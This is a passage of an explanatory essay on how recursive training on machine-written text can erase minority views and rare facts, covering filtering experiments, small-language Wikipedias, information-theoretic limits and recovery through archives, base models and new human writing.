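The same problem appeared with images. Qiao and colleagues divided a collection of small pictures unevenly among ten parties and used these partial collections as references. On a standard measure of error, randomly chosen generated images scored 106, while those chosen by three established selection methods scored 102, 115 and 116. When the parties built a joint reference without exchanging their pictures, the error fell to 85 with one method and 71 with another. On pictures of faces, however, all three established methods beat random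 choice even with a partial reference, perhaps because faces are so similar.

A test on text used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The filter kept the generated news summaries that shared the most wording with technology articles. On other topics, the resulting models soon did worse than models trained on randomly chosen summaries. Qiao and colleagues say the test was not comprehensive. It concerned topics, not opinions, but a filter whose reference texts came only from supporters of all-night lighting might well have a similar effect on arguments for darkness.

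### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Machine-written text has already overwhelmed some human-written collections in small languages. Greenlandic, which has roughly 60,000 speakers, had its own Wikipedia for about two decades. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a repost of the decision by Wikimedia's language committee, only one or two Greenlandic users contributed in that time. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later AI tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the committee agreed to close the edition.

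Other small Wikipedia editions have similar problems. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the Inuktitut edition's pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text.

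Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in a language with few speakers. A translation system trained on that text may learn its mistakes, and people may then use the system to write more articles. Jarvis and colleagues fear this loop. The Greenlandic case doesn't show that it damaged any model, because the committee judged the articles and not the systems trained on them. The case also suggests that the shortage of human writers came first, and that machine text then filled an edition almost nobody was writing or correcting. English Wikipedia has enough editors to police its articles, and in March 2026 it banned the use of language models to write them, with exceptions for copyediting and for translation from other editions.

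A minority view resembles a small language in some ways. Both have few writers, so a modest amount of machine-written text can exceed everything they produce. Outsiders may also write most of the text. People who didn't speak Greenlandic published almost all of the articles in it, and opponents and neutral summarisers may likewise write most of the training text about an unpopular position. In both cases, a filter tuned on mainstream text is bad at identifying authentic writing.

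But a model can reinvent a position on street lamps, whereas it can't work out Greenlandic grammar from English. Any speaker can also recognise bad Greenlandic as nonsense at once, while a fluent but distorted version of a minority argument may fool everyone except the people who hold the view. Greenlandic seems closer to the parish tally than to the street-lamp position, because the language and the tally each depend on a small body of text that a model can't rebuild from anything else. Removing the bad copies helps little if nobody writes good ones.

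## Can a lost view be recovered?

Shumailov and colleagues describe the defects caused by recursive training as irreversible. That is right if a view has disappeared entirely from the corpus and later models only copy what remains. But a model that doesn't offer a view may still contain it, and a model may be able to work out an argument it has never seen. In the street-lighting dispute, a model could probably recover both the position and the argument about drivers, but the parish council's accident tally would have to come from outside the training text.

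### When models only copy

If all new text is copied from old text, a view that disappears can never return, because zero is an absorbing state. The data processing inequality extends this from copying to any kind of processing, including summarising, translating and training. It concerns mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be the lost original, *D* the surviving text, and *Z* anything that people or machines produce from *D* alone. Then

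*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*).

In words, text derived only from earlier text cannot carry more information about a lost original than the earlier text did. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to models that train on their own output. If *Z*_*t* is the model at generation *t*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*_(*t*+1)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*_*t*).

Random sampling doesn't help, because the random draws have nothing to do with *X*.

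Suppose the council's tally of accidents in the dark winter could have been any number from 0 to 31, all equally likely. Someone who knows nothing else about the count is missing 5 bits of information, since 2⁵ = 32. The newsletter supplies all five. If both copies disappear, and the only trace is a sentence in another document saying that there were fewer than 16 accidents, that sentence supplies one bit, because it rules out half of the range. However many times models rewrite it, the best possible guess at the count will be right only one time in 16. If the sentence disappears as well, the chance falls to one in 32.

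The inequality rules out recovering lost information only within a closed chain. The textbook chapter *Quantum information theory* summarises it as "once information has been lost, it is gone forever". *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, includes the condition that there are no additional sources of information. A second copy in the parish archive is an additional source, so the inequality does not rule out recovery.

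### What a model can work out again

Unlike the tally, the argument about drivers may be possible to reconstruct from the surviving text. If every document making the argument disappeared, driving manuals would still explain that people choose their speed partly by how far they can see. Lamp manufacturers would still advertise that drivers see further on a lit road, and medical papers would still report that faster crashes cause worse injuries. None of these texts contains a criticism of street lighting, but together they imply that people drive faster on lit roads, which cancels some of the safety that lamps provide.

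This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the premises were already in the corpus. The result can still be useful, because real readers and models have limited computing power and have to work out what a text implies. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The inequality can make such results look worthless, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, because standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know everything the text implies. They propose a separate measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Computation can increase epiplexity even when it adds no information in the standard sense.

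Working out an argument also requires recognising a good one. If a model reaches the argument about drivers once in every 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once, among thousands of other ideas. Li and colleagues describe successful uses of synthetic data as combining random sampling, which supplies candidates, with an external signal that selects among them. In mathematics, that signal can come from a proof checker. Arguments about street lighting have no such checker, so a person or a fixed set of written criteria has to select among them.

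Letting the model select by itself is risky. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation, and then trained it repeatedly on its own judgments. It judged the same answers each round but accepted fewer each time, and eventually rejected almost all of them. Its individual criticisms remained plausible, so nothing in the training process revealed the problem.

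Researchers can use models trained only on old text to test how well machines reach ideas missing from their training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Given a few example programs, it wrote some correct ones in Python, a language created about sixty years after its cutoff. All the correct programs were a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This required a real inference, but most unusual arguments need a much longer chain of reasoning.

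Levine and colleagues leave open whether such models could arrive at major later discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 work on computation. A test would also have to rule out leaks, because a view that seems to have been reinvented may have survived somewhere in the corpus. The filter Levine and colleagues used to remove later text was imperfect, and the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

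*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900. It receives observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and has to reason about why that physics fails. The developer has to supply the observations because reasoning from the older text would not yield the results of an experiment nobody had done.

A model cannot replace lost testimony. It could write a moving letter from a villager who walked home by starlight in 1983, but the letter would not be evidence that anyone did. Readers may struggle to tell the difference. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and asked two humanities scholars to tell its writing from genuine Victorian prose. Both mistook about 40% of the genuine excerpts for machine writing. Two readers is a very small sample, but the result suggests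 that style is a poor guide to authenticity. Invented testimony could enter the record unnoticed, and people might dismiss a real letter recovered later as fake.

### Very rare is different from gone

A view that survives in even a few documents is much easier to recover than one that has disappeared. In the earlier calculation, where sampling at a temperature of 0.9 acts on whole views, a view that began at 10% appears in about 180 of 100,000 documents after ten generations. Someone who knew the temperature and the number of generations could estimate the view's original odds by raising its current odds to the power 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which gives an original share of almost exactly 10%. After fifteen generations, only about two documents remain. They still give an estimate of 9.7%, but if chance removes both, the estimate is zero.

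In practice, nobody knows the full history of a corpus this precisely, and the calculation recovers only the view's share, not the variety of the 10,000 documents that once supported it. Drift can't be reversed even in theory, because if a view falls from ten documents to three by chance, the remaining three don't show whether there used to be ten or one.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* examines the difference between low coverage and total disappearance. Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang who studied typicality bias) trained image generators for six rounds, using 128 pictures of T-shirts and bags in each. A fixed number of the pictures were new real ones, and the previous generator made the rest. A run failed if the final generator's chance of producing a typical bag was less than half the original. A run that fell below this level earlier but recovered by the end did not count as a failure.

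Bags made up 20% of the real pictures. In some runs, the researchers also added noise to the generated pictures before the next round. The last column shows the failure rate expected if each generator reproduced the proportions in its training data.

| New real pictures per round | Noise | Runs that failed | Prediction from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 128 | no | 42.2% | 21.7% |
| 72 of 128 | no | 8.9% | 3.7% |
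| 72 of 128 | yes | 35.4% | 21.0% |
| 112 of 128 | yes | 7.8% | 4.7% |

With new real pictures, bags could return after disappearing, since even a batch of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one bag. Yet typical bags were below half their original share in 42% of the runs with eight new pictures. The possibility of recovery therefore guarantees little, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often runs recovered.

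Assuming that a model copies faithfully led to an underestimate of the risk in all four settings. Other calculations that make this assumption, including most of those for the street-lighting corpus, may also be too optimistic.

Zhang and colleagues' method predicted these failure rates with an average error of 3.1 percentage points, using separate single rounds of training instead of complete six-round runs. On simple two-dimensional data, it worked about as well for nine of ten kinds of generator, with average errors between 2.6 and 5.7 points. It was off by 16.4 points for the tenth, a generator whose errors built up from round to round. If a similar method worked for text, developers could estimate the risk to a rare view while they still had documents to protect. But these were small experiments on images and two-dimensional points, and text may behave differently.

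### When the view is still in the model

Rare facts that a model seems to have lost are often still in it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

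GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored rare facts than popular ones, but were often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not reliably recall without it.

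This suggests that a better prompt can often recover views that a model gives only when asked. However, every fact in the test appears on Wikipedia, so the result may not extend to the parish tally, which appears in two copies of a newsletter. Each question also had one correct answer, so the results show little about whether a model can recall the best case for an unpopular position.

Asking the same question repeatedly is less effective. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and collected 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list and scored every answer with a classifier that uses the model's internal activity. For 9% of all the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong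 one, although the model had never produced it.

If an answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, its chance of appearing in any one attempt is probably below 0.3% but not necessarily zero, so it might turn up eventually. But the researchers could identify these cases only because they already knew the correct answer, and someone looking for a forgotten argument has no known answer to check against.

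Asking a model for alternatives without naming them has had mixed results. Prompts such as Verbalized Sampling, which ask for several answers with their probabilities, can widen the range of views a model gives. But in the climate experiment by Peter and colleagues, asking for 15 ideas as different as possible hardly ever brought back alternative economic systems. Asking for the missing view by name should work much better, but the user has to know of it already.

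Base models don't have the narrowing that post-training causes. If a base model expresses a view in 10% of its texts, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 texts will include it. If post-training lowers the figure to 1.2%, as in the earlier example, the chance falls to about 45%. Peter and colleagues found that base models raised several topics their assistant versions neglected. Sampling from the base model requires access to it, which many developers do not provide, and it can't recover views that the training corpus had already lost.

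Developers can also give rare text more weight in training. If they count each of the 300 documents containing the argument about drivers as ten, the argument's share of the corpus rises from 0.3% to 2.9%. The experiments with inserted passages and invented biographies suggest that this would help. Wyllie and colleagues also reduced the harm to social groups by balancing training batches, but nobody has shown that this restores minority opinions.

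Extra weight also amplifies flaws in the surviving documents. If opponents of the view wrote most of them, the model will learn the opponents' version more thoroughly. Extra weight cannot recover a view if no documents about it survive.

### Archives, libraries and people

Restoring a view that has disappeared from the corpus requires a source outside it. The most obvious source is web text archived before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which contains almost no machine-written pages. Developers can add this text to a new corpus or compare the two to see what has disappeared. The main limitation is that the archives hold only what crawlers saved. A newsletter that existed only on paper in 1983, for example, may never have been online.

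Old texts in libraries can restore some lost views. Enough of this writing survives to train a model on nothing else, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares five families of models trained on historical text, with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens. Asking a current model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it does not reliably remove the model's knowledge of later events.

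Scanning also causes losses. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, training on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but tends to insert modern facts into old documents. An argument is usually still readable with a few wrong letters, but a 3 misread as an 8 would make the tally wrong.

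Recovered text can also go through the same narrowing as any other text. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge their model's answers during post-training, and acknowledge that this inevitably gave the model some modern habits. An earlier version wrote in listicles after post-training. A developer who restored forgotten opinions to a corpus could lose them again at this stage, or earlier, when the text is filtered before training.

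More websites are limiting web archives' access to their pages. In January 2026, Nieman Lab reported that several large news publishers, including *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, were blocking the Internet Archive because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from its collections. In May, Deck and Tameez (2026) found in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that the practice had spread to local papers owned by chains such as McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) reports that Reddit also limits access, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that some European media do too.

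Restrictions on crawling could go further. In June 2026, Techdirt published a warning that some companies were trying to write limits on automated access into the internet's technical standards. Common Crawl was still producing snapshots in July 2026, when Bestvater and colleagues took their latest sample.

Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocking to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The comparison is fair with respect to preservation, although publishers understandably want to keep human writing away from AI companies. Nieman Lab reported that J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site *Stat*, told his followers the blocking was both terrible and rational. A blocked article isn't lost while its publisher keeps it online. But a council's accident count is most likely to appear in a local paper, and if that paper closes,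 there may be no other copy. Measures like this could therefore make rare evidence harder to recover.

People who still hold a lost view can write it down again. Suppose the view has disappeared from a corpus of 100,000 documents, and each new corpus consists of 90% faithful copies from the previous one and 10% new human writing. If supporters contribute two documents expressing the view to each new corpus, there will be 13 such documents on average after ten generations and about 20 in the long run. Supporters can also recognise a distorted version of their own argument, which an archive can't do. Once the last supporter has died or stopped writing, the view can be recovered only if somebody has recorded it.

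New observation can sometimes replace lost evidence. The parish council could switch its lamps off for another winter and count the accidents again. In the notation used by Li and colleagues, a new observation *S* raises the ceiling on what the next model can know to

*I*(*X*; *Z*_*t*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*_*t*),

where the second term is the information about *X* that *S* adds to what the present model contains. If *X* is the effect of lamps on safety, a new count could add a great deal. If *X* is what happened on those roads around 1983, it adds very little, because cars, headlights and traffic have all changed.

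### Knowing what is missing

All these remedies depend on someone noticing that a view is missing. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) concludes from the data processing inequality that "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it". A user can't ask a model for an argument they have never heard of, and a developer can't give extra weight to documents without knowing which ones matter.

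Statistics can show that something is missing, but not what it is. For example, the coverage estimate that Wright and colleagues used gives the chance that the next claim will be one not yet in the sample. A researcher can use it to decide whether to keep looking, but it doesn't identify the missing claims, and it doesn't cover claims the model no longer makes at all.

Software can compare a new corpus with an old archive and list the claims that appear only in the archive. The list would also include spam, outdated prices and ordinary mistakes, probably in far greater numbers than valuable minority views. Someone would have to decide which losses matter, and the people best able to judge may be the few who still hold the missing views.

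Surviving documents can also point to missing ones. A rebuttal shows that somebody once made the argument it answers, and a footnote can name a report that no longer exists online. If a later newsletter printed a letter complaining about the council's count, a reader could follow it to the parish archive. If no surviving text mentions the count, it will be recovered only if someone remembers it or happens to open the 1983 newsletter.
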